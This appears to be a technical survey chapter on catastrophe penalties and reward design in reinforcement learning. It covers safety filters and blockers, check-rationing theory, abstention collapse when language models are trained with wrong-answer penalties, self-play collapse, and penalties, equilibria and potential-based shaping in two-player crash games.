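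They also set P by hand instead of using the value from their horizon bound. Larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations during training but slower growth in reward. P can reduce training failures in this method because the agent may incur the penalty in simulation before it fails in reality. Some failures still occurred. The networks start untrained, so the algorithm first collects real data by taking random actions.

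Errors in the model limit how far ahead the agent can predict, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If every step multiplies an error by 1.2, the error is about 6 times as large after 10 steps and about 9,000 times as large after 50. But the simulation has to be long enough to reach the failure. If a car needs 30 steps to stop, a 10-step simulation won't show a collision until it is too late to stop.

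If the model misses a danger, the agent may fail in reality, and the new data will correct the model. But when the model predicts a danger that does not exist, the agent stays away and never collects the data that would correct it. These false alarms cause no catastrophes, though they can keep the agent from learning the task, as an excessive penalty can.

In their theory, Thomas and colleagues account for model error by having the model predict a set of possible next states, which must always include the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set. If any action is worth at least as much as receiving the lowest ordinary reward forever, the action with the highest value is safe. In unfamiliar places the set has to be large, so often no action meets this condition and the theorem does not apply. The guarantee also does not cover the algorithm they tested, because it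 averages over its networks' predictions instead of using the worst one. Using the worst one was too cautious and harmed exploration.

### Combining a blocker with a model

The overseer in *Trial without Error* only had to recognise catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) combined a Blocker with a learned model to prevent catastrophes that the agent must act earlier to avoid. Before each move, their algorithm simulates the agent's current policy several steps ahead. If the Blocker predicts a catastrophe at any step, a planner chooses a different action.

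In one task, a puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck can stop at once in one version of the task, but needs about 13 moves to stop from full speed in the other. Blocking without simulation worked in the first version but not in the second, nor in three tasks with a robot arm or a walking robot. With simulation, the agent had almost no catastrophes in either version of the puck task. It also had fewer than the other methods in the remaining tasks, except where a method had learned too little to reach the danger. For example, an agent trained with PPO had few catastrophes in a task with an obstacle until it learned to walk as far as the obstacle, and then the number rose suddenly.

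The method also adds an exploration bonus for states where the networks' predictions differ, but reduces the bonus as the Blocker's estimate of danger rises. This encourages the agent to explore unfamiliar states that appear safe. A uniform bonus would also draw the agent towards unfamiliar dangers, so this method addresses the conflict between P and exploration more directly.

A penalty was still useful with blocking. When Xu and colleagues removed the penalty for getting close to the forbidden area, the puck's results varied and its policy never became optimal, because the agent had little reason to avoid actions that the planner would replace. A very large penalty near the area reduced catastrophes further but made learning harder.

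Human oversight took about 3 hours for the puck and arm tasks and 5 hours for the walking robot, at roughly 0.1 seconds per label. To see enough dangerous situations in that time, the researchers started some episodes near the obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn to stay away.

### Guarantees and the knowledge they require

Recent methods can rule out catastrophes during training if the designer knows enough beforehand. Yun and colleagues divide training into two phases. The agent first learns a backup policy that returns the vehicle or drone to a small region where a simple controller is certain to keep it safe, and then learns the task. A final layer of the network replaces each proposed action with the closest one that still lets the backup policy rescue the vehicle or drone.

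The guarantee for the second phase holds however bad the task policy is, so it covers even an untrained agent. It requires deterministic dynamics that are known exactly, and a proof that the simple controller keeps the system safe within the small region. The agent must also start in a state from which the backup policy can reach that region in time. The first phase has no such guarantee and its episodes can end in failure, so it should be run in a simulator.

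Like the safety filter of Oh and colleagues (2025), the layer has to stay in place after training. When Yun and colleagues removed it from the trained drone, none of the test episodes were safe. When they added it to a policy trained without it, every episode was safe, but the drone followed its course 41% to 45% less accurately. Training with the layer therefore improved performance, but the drone still needed the layer to fly safely.

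Oh and colleagues' filter needs a simulation accurate enough to confirm that the car can still stop. Any method that certifies a state before the agent visits it, such as the 2026 method based on confidence bounds, must start from known safe states and rely on an assumption about how unvisited states resemble visited ones. If that assumption is wrong, the method may certify an unsafe state.

With these methods, the designer does not have to choose P, but a guarantee against catastrophes requires knowledge of what leads to them. To use a penalty, the designer only needs to know which outcomes are catastrophic.

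### Rationing checks

Online learning theory studies how much a learner loses while it is still learning, and can show what a learner needs to avoid catastrophes efficiently. Suppose a learner chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds. Each action has a reward R between 0 and 1 and a probability C of causing a catastrophe, and an adversary may change both in every round. The action's net payoff is R − P × C, where P is the penalty for a catastrophe.

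In each round the learner either acts or checks an action. If it acts, it receives the payoff but does not observe it. A check, which might be a simulation or a human review, reveals the action's reward and risk but earns nothing and does no harm. The learner's regret is the difference between its total payoff and that of the best single action over all rounds.

Standard algorithms have a regret bound proportional to the range of the payoffs, so a huge P makes the bound useless. The remedy is to cap the penalty at a moderate number z during learning, and to check each chosen action with a probability of at least

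P × C / z, or 1 if this exceeds 1

With P = 1,000 and z = 10, the learner checks actions with a 0.1% risk at least one time in ten, and actions with a risk of 1% or more every time. Capping the penalty therefore cannot make the learner miss a serious danger, because it never takes an action whose true penalty exceeds the cap.

If z grows as T^(1/6) and the learner checks every action at a rate of at least T^(−1/6), then with high probability both its regret and its number of checks grow no faster than T^(5/6), whatever the value of P. The average regret per round therefore approaches zero, but halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. The expected number of catastrophes is on the order of T/P. In this model, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, a larger P reduces catastrophes during learning, because the learner can discover risks without causing catastrophes.

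The result depends on strong assumptions. At least one action must always be free of risk, which is true of a robot that can stand still but not of a car on a motorway. The agent also needs estimates of how often to check each action. These must never be too low, and their total must stay within a constant factor of the ideal. An agent that starts without any knowledge of the risks does not have these estimates.

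A learner can instead ask a person which action is safe, but the answers have to help it in later situations. Suppose every situation offers two actions, and a new coin toss decides which one is fatal. Earlier answers are no help in the next situation, and a learner that guesses ten times without asking has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving. But if the safe action depends only on which of 50 kinds of situation the learner is in, and the learner can tell them apart, 50 questions are enough for any number of rounds.

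Questions can also help an agent recognise mistakes that it cannot undo, such as knocking an object off a table it cannot reach under. After such a mistake, every later state in the episode is irreversible too. The agent can therefore locate the mistake by asking a person whether the middle state of the episode is reversible, then asking about the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For an episode of 1,000 moves, this takes about ten questions. Because the agent has already made the mistake, the answers can protect only later episodes.

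## Penalties for wrong answers in language model training

When a language model answers questions, the main failure to avoid is stating a falsehood confidently, and the safe option is to say "I don't know". Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. If a correct answer scores 1 and any other response scores 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, so the model learns to guess. A penalty for wrong answers removes that incentive, but it can also teach the model to decline questions it could have answered.

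### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs P and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is q, an answer is worth q − P × (1 − q) on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining only if

q > P / (1 + P)

The threshold is 0.5 at P = 1, 0.82 at P = 4.5 and 0.9 at P = 9. The same inequality determined whether the untrained robot should try for its goal or wait. Here the designer can also use it to choose P, for example by setting P to 9 to get answers only when the model is at least 90% sure.

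Stating the penalty in the prompt is not enough to make models abstain when they should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0.

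### How training can end in constant abstention

Many developers use group-relative training, in which the model responds to each question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get the response's advantage. It then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The best-known version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

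Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to the original. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analysed how this training can fail. In one of their examples, the model has a 90% chance of being right on the easy half of the questions and a 20% chance on the hard half. With a wrong-answer penalty of P = 4.5, it should answer only the easy questions. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so answering everything loses about 1.5 per question.

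Training therefore makes answering less likely. If each question had its own parameter, this would happen mainly on the hard questions, and Che and colleagues prove that the model would end up close to the correct rule. But a language model shares parameters across questions, so losses on hard questions can also make it decline easy ones.

Let p be the probability of answering, which the model calculates from an internal score v with the logistic function. The reward then pushes v with a strength of

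p × (1 − p) × average gain from answering

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Once the model rarely answers, it has almost no opportunity to learn that answering easy questions increases its reward.

The anchor weakens for the same reason. Its pull is

β × p × (1 − p) × (distance of v from its original value)

If the original model answers 88% of questions, then at p = 0.001, v is more than four times as far from its original value as at p = 0.5, but the pull back toward that value is about 56 times weaker. The pull from an entropy reward weakens in the same way.

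When every sampled response to a question abstains, all the rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the reward produces no update. With eight responses per question and a probability p = 0.001 that each one answers, only about one group in 125 contains an answer. Some algorithms discard groups that produce no update and sample new ones, but Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update per sampled response unchanged.

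The problem can be hard to see from the reward curve. In the example, a model that starts by answering 88% of both kinds of question has an average reward of about −1.3, which rises towards 0 as the model stops answering. The agents in MysteryPath similarly retreated to cells without a penalty.

These proofs cover simplified models and require three conditions: answering everything must lose on average, questions must share a bounded internal signal, and the model must be able to choose to abstain during training. In the theory, the model can also start answering again, but this may take a very long time.

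Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem because it can remove the effect of P. In a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of P. Training then behaves as though P were 1. At P = 9, it encourages the model to answer questions it gets right 60% of the time, although these answers earn an average reward of −3. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that P affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare in the paper's training runs.

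### The collapse in trained models

Che and colleagues also trained real language models, using an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation, on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions chosen so that answering everything would lose on average. On 500 held-out questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B usually got right, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

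In a control version, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that losses on hard questions had stopped the model from answering easy ones. By the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the anchor gradient was almost 0, as the theory predicts.

In a single run, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed within ten updates. It rarely answered for about 6,000 updates, then recovered before update 7,900. In all the tests, the model had to use its first word to choose between answering and refusing, so the results don't show how often a model that refuses in ordinary, free-form text would collapse in the same way.

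### Training confidence instead of abstention

The repair that Che and colleagues propose takes abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, the developer shows an answer only if c exceeds P / (1 + P), and can change P without retraining. The model gives wrong answers throughout training, but they do no harm because no user sees them. A robot that damages itself with each failure could not train this way.

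The weight α must be greater than 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports a confidence of 0 scores 1. Training would then reward the model for getting worse at hard questions.

In a simulation at P = 4.5, the best policy answered 46.9% of questions, the model with confidence reports answered 44.2%, and the model trained with the penalty answered none. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, confidence training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues used a small added layer to read confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test whether a model can learn to state it reliably in words.

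### Trials that reduced false answers

Other researchers have used error penalties without a collapse. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with P = 1 on factual questions accompanied by retrieved documents. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewards on multiple-choice medical questions. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied them to short factual questions as a baseline for its own method. All three used GRPO. The table orders their results by the model's average score under these rewards before training.

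| Model and study | Score before | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Abstains after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Jha and colleagues | +0.38 | 65.4% → 55.7% | 27.3% → 27.0% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wei and colleagues | +0.05 | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 24% |
| Granite-2B, Jha and colleagues | −0.04 | 44.8% → 15.0% | 48.6% → 6.0% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues | −0.17 | 38.7% → 34.9% | 55.3% → 11.5% | 54% |
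| Qwen2.5-7B, Gao and colleagues | −0.22 | 23.0% → 11.9% | 44.5% → 5.1% | 83% |

The two models that began with a positive score still answered most questions after training, while the three that began with a negative score declined most of them. This fits the condition that a collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average. Che and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the success of TruthRL and *TIAR* (2026), another method that used P = 1.

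A designer would want part of this pattern, since a weaker model should decline to answer more often. But Granite-2B gave two thirds fewer right answers, and Qwen3-4B, which avoided a collapse, did not give noticeably fewer wrong answers. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so their figures are imprecise.

The outcome also depended on training details. In Gao and colleagues' baseline, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question when each update used a batch of 64. They attribute this to groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always earns the higher reward. Early in training, these groups were the most common of those that affected abstention.

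Their own method delays most of the pressure to abstain. For the first half of training, right answers to half the questions earn a reward and all other responses earn 0, so a group of eight responses has no effect if none is right. On the remaining questions, and on all questions in the second half, abstaining earns 1 if none of the eight responses is right and −1 if any is. Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%, and its right answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%.

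A model has to sample both answers and abstentions before it can learn when to use each. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers throughout the first half of training, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the later stage had no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues had the same problem on open-ended mathematics, where Granite-2B almost never said "I don't know" before training and reinforcement learning alone did not teach it to.

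Mohamadi and colleagues tested larger penalties on logic puzzles with Qwen3-1.7B. Without a penalty, the trained model got about 15% wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 reduced this to below 2%, and the puzzles the model declined to answer were mostly hard ones. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around update 80 but only 10% by update 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

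If it answered everything, the model trained without a penalty would break even at a P of about 5, which is roughly where the trouble began. The break-even point is only a rough guide, because on competition mathematics a different model would have broken even at about P = 8, yet training at P = 10 did not collapse. Wrong answers were 2.75%, compared with 11.4% without a penalty, and the model declined 34% of problems. It had first been trained briefly on the answer format. The puzzle and mathematics models both also learned from an algorithm that keeps the size of P in the advantages.

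He and colleagues also kept the size of P and trained one model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt. A target of t corresponds to a penalty of t / (1 − t), which is 9 for a target of 90%. They multiplied all the rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ to stop high targets from dominating the updates, and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. This scaling leaves the threshold unchanged. Abstention fluctuated sharply when b was fixed at 0, and the model hardly distinguished the targets when b was fixed at 1.

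With the schedule, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. Accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% target. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the model behaved almost identically at every target.

A KL anchor can still help before a collapse. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) credits a moderate anchor with preserving accuracy in a model that learned to abstain on 55.2% of questions in one factual test. This is consistent with the collapse analysis, because the anchor loses its effect only when the model almost always abstains.

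### A penalty with no safe option

Training can also collapse when the model has no safe behavior to fall back on. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model in two roles, writer and solver. The writer received an answer, searched for information and wrote a question that led to that answer. The solver then tried to answer the question. The writer received a higher reward when the solver failed, but only if the question had the right format and could be answered from the writer's search results.

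An invalid question normally earned a reward of 0, and the share of valid questions rose from near zero to about 50% during training. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues changed the reward for an invalid question to −0.1. The share of valid questions fell towards zero, and the writer's average reward approached −0.1. The solver's reward rose, but only because it kept training on a fixed store of old questions.

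Lu and colleagues explain that the penalty pushed the writer away from what it was doing. Its outputs became more random, more of them were invalid, and the additional penalties pushed it further. A model that collapses into abstention, by contrast, settles on one response that incurs no penalty. The writer had no such response, since anything other than a valid question incurred a penalty of 0.1.

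The training algorithm, REINFORCE, helps explain why such a small change mattered. Here it multiplied each update by the reward without first subtracting an average. A reward of 0 therefore caused no update, so the writer learned only from its valid questions. A reward of −0.1 makes the sampled question less likely but does not show what to write instead.

Suppose 2% of a batch of 256 questions are valid and earn 0.5 each, while the rest are penalized 0.1 each. The rewards total about 2.6 and the penalties about −25, so most of the update pushes the writer away from invalid questions. Averaged over every question the writer could produce, most of these pushes would cancel out, but with one sample per answer they add a lot of noise. Subtracting the average reward of −0.088 would shrink the penalty on each invalid question from 0.1 to 0.012. Mohamadi and colleagues subtracted group averages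 in this way, and their training did not fail under a penalty of P/2 for badly formatted responses.

The −0.1 experiment also kept old questions for the whole run, whereas the main version cleared them every ten updates. This difference probably does not explain the collapse, because training with a reward of 0 still worked when Lu and colleagues kept every old question.

Lu and colleagues' filter for invalid questions did not prevent the collapse either. It kept those questions away from the solver, but it could not supply valid ones once the writer stopped producing them. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that a strict filter on the training data kept self-play stable under every reward they tried, but they tried only rewards that differed in how correctness was measured.

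## How penalties and shaping change a two-player game

In a game between two learners, a penalty makes the penalised agent more cautious, and the opponent can then learn to exploit that caution. The thresholds for P in a single-agent task leave out the opponent's adaptation, because they are based on an environment whose rules don't change with the penalty.

### Markov games and equilibria

A Markov game extends reinforcement learning to several players. In each state, the players choose actions at the same time, and the next state depends on all of their choices. Each player has its own reward and tries to maximise its own return. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. A general-sum game has no such restriction.

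A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a one-player problem, this is an optimal policy. A two-player game can have several equilibria with different returns, and in some games the players have to randomise. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so in equilibrium both players choose at random.

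A player's best policy depends on what its opponent does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that if the opponent's policy never changes, the player faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the opponent is part of the environment. But the opponent learns from its own reward, so if a designer changes that reward, the opponent behaves differently, and the first player may need a new policy even though its own reward is the same. When both players learn at once, each faces a changing environment, so the usual proof that Q-learning converges does not apply.

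### The crash game

Two racers reach a gap that is wide enough for only one car. Each must decide at the same moment whether to go or yield. The table shows one racer's reward for each combination of choices.

| | Other racer goes | Other racer yields |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −P | 1 |
| Yield | −1 | 0 |

If the other racer goes with probability q, the expected rewards are

going: (1 − q) − qP

yielding: −q

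Going is better by 1 − qP. A racer should therefore go if q is below 1/P and yield if q is above it.

If the crash penalty P is below 1, crashing reduces a racer's reward less than letting the other pass, so both racers always go and crash. If P is above 1, the game has one equilibrium in which both racers use the same strategy. Each goes with probability 1/P, which makes the other's expected reward the same whether it goes or yields. They crash with probability 1/P².

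| P | Each racer goes | Crash | Both yield | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | −0.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 81% | −0.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | −0.01 |

A single agent facing a fixed risk switches from always taking it to never taking it once P passes a threshold. In this equilibrium, however, the crash rate falls gradually as P rises and never reaches zero, because going becomes more attractive as the other racer becomes more careful. A crash rate of one in a million requires P = 1,000. Larger penalties also make both racers passive, and at P = 10 neither goes in 81% of encounters.

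The opponent's reward can matter as much as a racer's own. Suppose the first racer's reward is fixed and includes a loss of 10 for a crash. If the second racer loses only 0.5 in a crash, it always goes, so the first should always yield. If the designer instead makes the second racer lose 10 in a crash and adds a penalty for going that is larger than its reward for passing, the second racer always yields, so the first should always go.

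### How a heavy penalty invites bullying

For any P above 1, the game has two more equilibria, in which one racer always goes and the other always yields. The racer that goes receives 1 and has no reason to change. The other receives −1 but would lose P if it went. These racers never crash, so a test that counted only crashes would give both a perfect score, although one of them loses every encounter.

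Unequal penalties can push training towards one of these outcomes. Suppose two racers with separate policies each start by going half the time, with a penalty of 10 for the first and 2 for the second. Going is worse than yielding by 4 on average for the first racer, so it learns to yield. The second racer does equally well either way at first, but going becomes better for it once the first racer goes less often. Eventually the second always goes and the first always yields, so the heavier penalty makes the first racer safe but lets the second exploit it.

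There is also an equilibrium in which both of these racers randomise. Each goes just often enough to leave the other indifferent, so the racer with the penalty of 10 goes half the time and the racer with the penalty of 2 only a tenth of the time. They are unlikely to learn this equilibrium, because any small departure from these probabilities tends to grow.

The same can happen with equal penalties if the racers have separate policies. If one goes with probability slightly below 1/P, the other does better by going every time. In self-play, where an agent trains against a copy of itself, one policy controls both cars, so it can't learn to have one always go and the other always yield. It learns to go more often when q is below 1/P and less often when q is above it. If it settles at 1/P, crashes continue at a rate of 1/P².

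A shared signal can prevent both crashes and bullying. Suppose both racers see a fair coin toss that determines which one goes and which one yields. With P above 1, each does best by following the toss as long as the other does. They never crash, and each has an average reward of 0. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

Garrido-Merchán works through a similar game with different payoffs. When the players randomise separately, they crash in one encounter out of nine and get a combined payoff of 9.33. The best signal eliminates the crashes and raises the combined payoff to 10.5. Both policies must receive the signal whenever they act, including after training. On a track, a rule that the car behind gives way could serve the same purpose.

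### Why a zero-sum reward cannot punish a shared crash

To make the crash game zero-sum, a designer could pay each racer P whenever the other crashes. When they crash together, each racer then receives

−P + P = 0

If the other racer yields, a racer now gets 1 for going and 0 for yielding. If the other goes, it gets 0 for going and −1 for yielding. Going is better in both cases, so both racers go and crash every time, however large P is.

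A zero-sum game that treats both players alike cannot penalize them for a shared crash. Equal treatment requires both players to get the same reward for the crash, and the zero-sum condition requires those rewards to add up to zero, so both must be zero. The designer could instead penalize one racer by P and reward the other by P, but the second racer would then benefit from crashes and the first would have to yield every time.

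A zero-sum reward can still punish a failure that affects only one player. If a car leaves the track on its own, its reward can fall by a penalty P while its rival's rises by P. But this also rewards the rival for forcing the car off.

Subtracting only part of the opponent's reward weakens the crash penalty without removing it. If each racer receives its own reward minus a fraction k of the other's, the equilibrium probability of going becomes

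(1 + k) / (P × (1 − k)), or 1 if this exceeds 1

At P = 10, the crash rate is 1% for k = 0, 9% for k = 0.5 and 100% for k = 0.9.

To penalise a shared catastrophe, the designer therefore has to leave the zero-sum setting and give up its worst-case guarantees. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected return, and an equilibrium policy earns at least that much against any opponent. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that value iteration finds this return if it solves a small game at each state instead of picking the best action.

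The crash game has no such guarantee. At P = 10, a racer that goes 10% of the time has an expected return of −0.1 in equilibrium, but −1.9 against an opponent that always goes. The best return it can guarantee is −1, by always yielding.

Policies from different equilibria also can't be combined safely. Suppose two training runs each produce a racer that always goes and one that always yields. If a designer pairs the two that always go, they crash in every encounter. In a zero-sum game, equilibrium policies from separate runs still form an equilibrium. General-sum games are harder to solve than zero-sum games, too. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2005 proof that no method can find a stationary equilibrium in every general-sum Markov game from the players' action values alone.

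### Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

Sometimes a designer wants faster learning without changing the game. Potential-based shaping gives each state s a fixed score Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for a move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential must be 0 in every state that ends the episode.

Suppose an episode starts in s₀, passes through s₁ and s₂, and ends in s₃. The discounted shaping terms add up to

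[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ cancel in the discounted sum, and Φ(s₃) is 0 because the episode ends there. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which no policy can change because the starting state is fixed. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0, the three shaping terms are 0.25, 0.22 and −0.8, and their discounted sum is −0.2. If the episode ended on the first move, the only shaping term would also be −0.2.

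In a game, each player i can have its own potential Φᵢ. Shaping changes that player's return by −Φᵢ(s₀), whatever policies the players use. So a change of policy that would not have raised a player's return before shaping will not raise it afterwards.

In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved that if every player's shaping term is potential-based, the original and shaped stochastic games (also called Markov games) have the same Nash equilibria. They also proved that if the terms are not potential-based, shaping changes the equilibria for some choice of transitions and rewards. Devlin and Kudenko published the first result while that paper was under review, and Ng, Harada and Russell had proved the single-agent version in 1999.

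The proof of the second direction uses a game in which only one player's choice matters. That player can move straight to the end or go through a middle state. Let Δ be the total shaping reward on the longer route minus that on the direct route. With potential-based shaping, Δ is always 0. Suppose the original game gives a reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for the longer one. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 before shaping and worse by Δ/2 afterwards.

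A shaping term that is not potential-based can still leave a game's equilibria unchanged. For example, raising the crash penalty from 0.2 to 0.5 is not potential-based, but both racers still go every time. Raising it to 2 does change the equilibria. Exploration bonuses may also change them, because the agent keeps the bonus after leaving the new state, which means the bonus is not potential-based.

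Potential-based shaping cannot replace a penalty for catastrophe. Suppose a designer gives the cells next to a lava pit a potential of −5, with γ = 0.9. Stepping into one of these cells from a cell with potential 0 gives the agent a shaping reward of −4.5. If the agent then falls into the lava, where the potential is 0, it receives a shaping reward of 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting and cancels the earlier −4.5. Giving the lava itself a potential of −5 would break the rule that final states have potential 0, and would amount to an ordinary penalty of 4.5 for falling in.

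Shaping also preserves the guarantees of a zero-sum game. If the players have different potentials, their shaped rewards may not cancel at each step, but their returns still add up to the same constant under every policy.

Shaping can change how the players learn. In Q-learning, it has the same effect as starting from different value estimates. Lu and colleagues show that if a state's potential equals the player's equilibrium value for that state, the player can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. Designers rarely know these values, and in a general-sum game different equilibria can have different values. Garrido-Merchán repeats a warning from Devlin and Kudenko that shaping can affect which equilibrium the players reach. In a longer version of the crash game, shaping could therefore determine which racer becomes the bully.

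### Choosing incentives by predicting the equilibrium

A designer who wants to change the outcome has to predict how the players will respond to new rewards. In the crash game, the penalty P affects the crash rate only through that response. If the racers kept their old policies, a larger penalty would reduce their reward more for each crash, but they would crash just as often.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games*, developed a method that takes this response into account. Its inputs are a loss that measures how far the outcome is from what the designer wants, a set of adjustable incentives θ that enter the players' rewards, and a program that finds an equilibrium. The method repeats three steps:

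1. Find the equilibrium policies for the current incentives.
2. Calculate how those policies would change if the incentives changed slightly.
3. Adjust the incentives in the direction that reduces the loss.

The second step does not require solving the game again. At the equilibrium, a small change of policy brings neither player any gain, so the gradient u of each player's return with respect to its own policy is zero. If θ changes, the policies must move by just enough to bring u back to zero:

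change in policies per unit of θ = −(∂u/∂policies)⁻¹ × ∂u/∂θ

In the equilibrium where both racers go with the same probability q, u = 1 − qP and θ is the penalty P. The formula then gives a change in q of −q/P, or −1/P², per unit of penalty. By this estimate, raising P from 2 to 2.1 lowers each racer's probability of going by 2.5 percentage points, close to the true figure of 2.4.

The method needs a single equilibrium to follow, but a zero-sum game can have several. Wang and colleagues therefore reward the players for entropy, which leaves only one equilibrium. The weight on entropy must be small to keep this equilibrium close to the original game's. With γ = 0.99, four actions per player and an allowed error of 0.1 in return, their bound on the weight is about 0.00018.

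The experiments used two small grid games to test the method. In one, players collect rocks, papers and scissors and then compare their collections. In the other, a predator chases prey that is trying to reach its nest. The players tended to settle into habits that left much of the grid unvisited, and the designer's loss was lower when the players visited more of the grid. The adjustable incentives were two bonuses for reaching certain cells. Whenever one player collected a bonus, the other lost the same amount, so the games remained zero-sum.

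The table compares the method with two alternatives that search for good incentives without calculating how the equilibrium will move.

| Method | Equilibria solved | Hours for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through the equilibrium | 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Grid search | 100 | 3 | 300 |

The first method also reached a lower loss than the best result from grid search. In the predator game, the prey learned to circle the grid and visit the bonus cells instead of staying in one place. The advantage over grid search should grow with the number of incentives, because testing ten levels for each of ten bonuses would require solving ten billion games.

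The theory guarantees only that the incentives approach a point where small changes no longer help, and other incentives may still work better. It also assumes that the program in the first step converges to the equilibrium. The experiments used a more practical program that the convergence proofs do not cover.

This method keeps the rewards zero-sum, so it cannot add a penalty for a shared crash. Wang and colleagues describe an extension to general-sum games, but it requires monotonicity, a condition the crash game does not satisfy. With a large enough entropy reward, the crash game would still have only one equilibrium. At P = 10, an entropy weight of 2.5 is enough, but each racer then goes about 30% of the time and the crash rate rises from 1% to about 9%.

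In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change to a zero-sum game's rewards that makes the designer's chosen policies the only equilibrium, so that any method of solving the game will find them. In a one-step game, this is possible only if both policies choose among the same number of actions and the desired value lies within the range of permitted rewards.

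Two racers that always yield meet the condition on actions. However, to make this the only equilibrium in a zero-sum crash game, the designer must reward a racer less for passing than for letting the other pass. That would prevent crashes but leave the racers no reason to compete for the gap.

In a general-sum game, a small change in the rewards can make one equilibrium disappear and another appear, so there may be no gradient to follow. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) avoids this problem by using correlated equilibria, which assume that the players share a signal. Exactly one correlated equilibrium has the highest entropy, and it almost always changes smoothly with the rewards if players may fall slightly short of their best response. One neural network predicts this equilibrium, and its gradients train a second network to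 choose the incentives. The researchers trained a single system for one-step games with two to sixteen actions per player.

The crash rate at a given penalty depends on which equilibrium the racers reach. At P = 10, they crash in about 3.7% of encounters under the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, in 1% when each randomises independently, and never when they follow the coin toss. A designer who chose P by assuming one of these equilibria would misjudge the crash rate if training led to another.

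## Shaping rewards for competitive training

A designer who wants an agent to win a two-player game can reward it with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This reward is zero-sum, and the agent can earn it only by winning. But the agent learns nothing from it until it can sometimes win. If two untrained humanoid robots fall over at the start of every race, neither reaches the finish, every episode has the same result, and no action looks better than any other. Designers therefore add rewards for progress or penalties for particular mistakes, or start the agents in easier positions. Each of these changes can also affect what the opponent learns.

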